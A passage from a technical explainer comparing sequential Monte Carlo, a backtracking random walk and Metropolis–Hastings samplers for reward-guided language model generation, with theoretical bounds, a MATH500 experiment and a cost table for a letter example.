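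*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* compares running times under its own assumptions. Its bound for SMC grows with T²/δ, where δ is the permitted distance from the target. Its bounds for VGB and for a single guided text corrected by Metropolis–Hastings steps grow with T³ · log(1/δ). SMC therefore has the better bound for long texts at moderate accuracy, and the Markov chain methods have the better bounds when δ must be very small. SMC's bound is also much more sensitive to abrupt changes in the estimates, since it grows with the sixth power of the largest factor by which the value changes in one step.

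To test their theory, Golowich and colleagues used a language model with one prompt as the base model and the same model with a different prompt as the target. The exact value of a partial text is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. SMC's sampling error correlated strongly with how much the two next-token distributions differed and, when the researchers varied the accuracy of the values, with how inaccurate they were.

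The theory predicted results less well on mathematics. SMC with 32 particles beat best-of-32 on most MATH500 problems, with 100 runs of each method per problem. But more accurate values were not associated with more correct answers, and the share of correct answers was often higher when the estimated divergence was larger. One possible reason is that a value function that exaggerates the difference between good and bad openings helps SMC find a single right answer, even though it makes the samples match the target distribution less closely.

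### Weights, particles or erased tokens

The table roughly compares the computation each method needs in the letter example with ε = 0.1. For methods that use weighted texts or particles, it gives the number needed to reduce the relative variance of the estimate of Z to 0.1. For the walk, it gives the approximate number of moves to the first complete text.

| Letters | Distance from target, guidance alone | Weighted texts | Particles with resampling | Moves of the walk |
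|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 87 | 24 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 72 billion | 239 | 100 million |

Weights alone have the correct limit at every length, but their variance is too high for them to be useful on the longest texts. Resampling works well because each error shows up in the weights one letter later. At 10,000 letters, the particles draw about 2.4 million letters in total, compared with the walk's 100 million moves.

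A mistake that shows up late is harder to correct with particles, because resampling cannot restore a good opening after dropping every particle that begins with it. The walk can return to the beginning and try the opening again. If an opening's value is too low, the walk rarely enters it but also rarely erases it once there, because both moves have the same low score. The opening therefore still gets the right share of the walk's complete texts in the long run.

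But backtracking is slow. To change a choice made 500 tokens earlier, the walk must erase all 500 tokens one at a time, and with accurate values it is as likely to add a token as to erase one. The Metropolis–Hastings samplers for power distributions can jump back in a single move, but must then regenerate everything after the cut. The walk uses little memory, since it holds only one text and can discard the last cache entry when it erases a token.

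Backtracking still needs reasonable values. If ψ is zero for a partial text that could still end well, the walk, like SMC, never produces any completion of that text. Values that are nonzero but very inaccurate, like the swapped twist in the two-token example, can make the walk much slower. If the values are wrong by up to a factor of ten, the bound on the number of steps is 10,000 times the bound for exact values.
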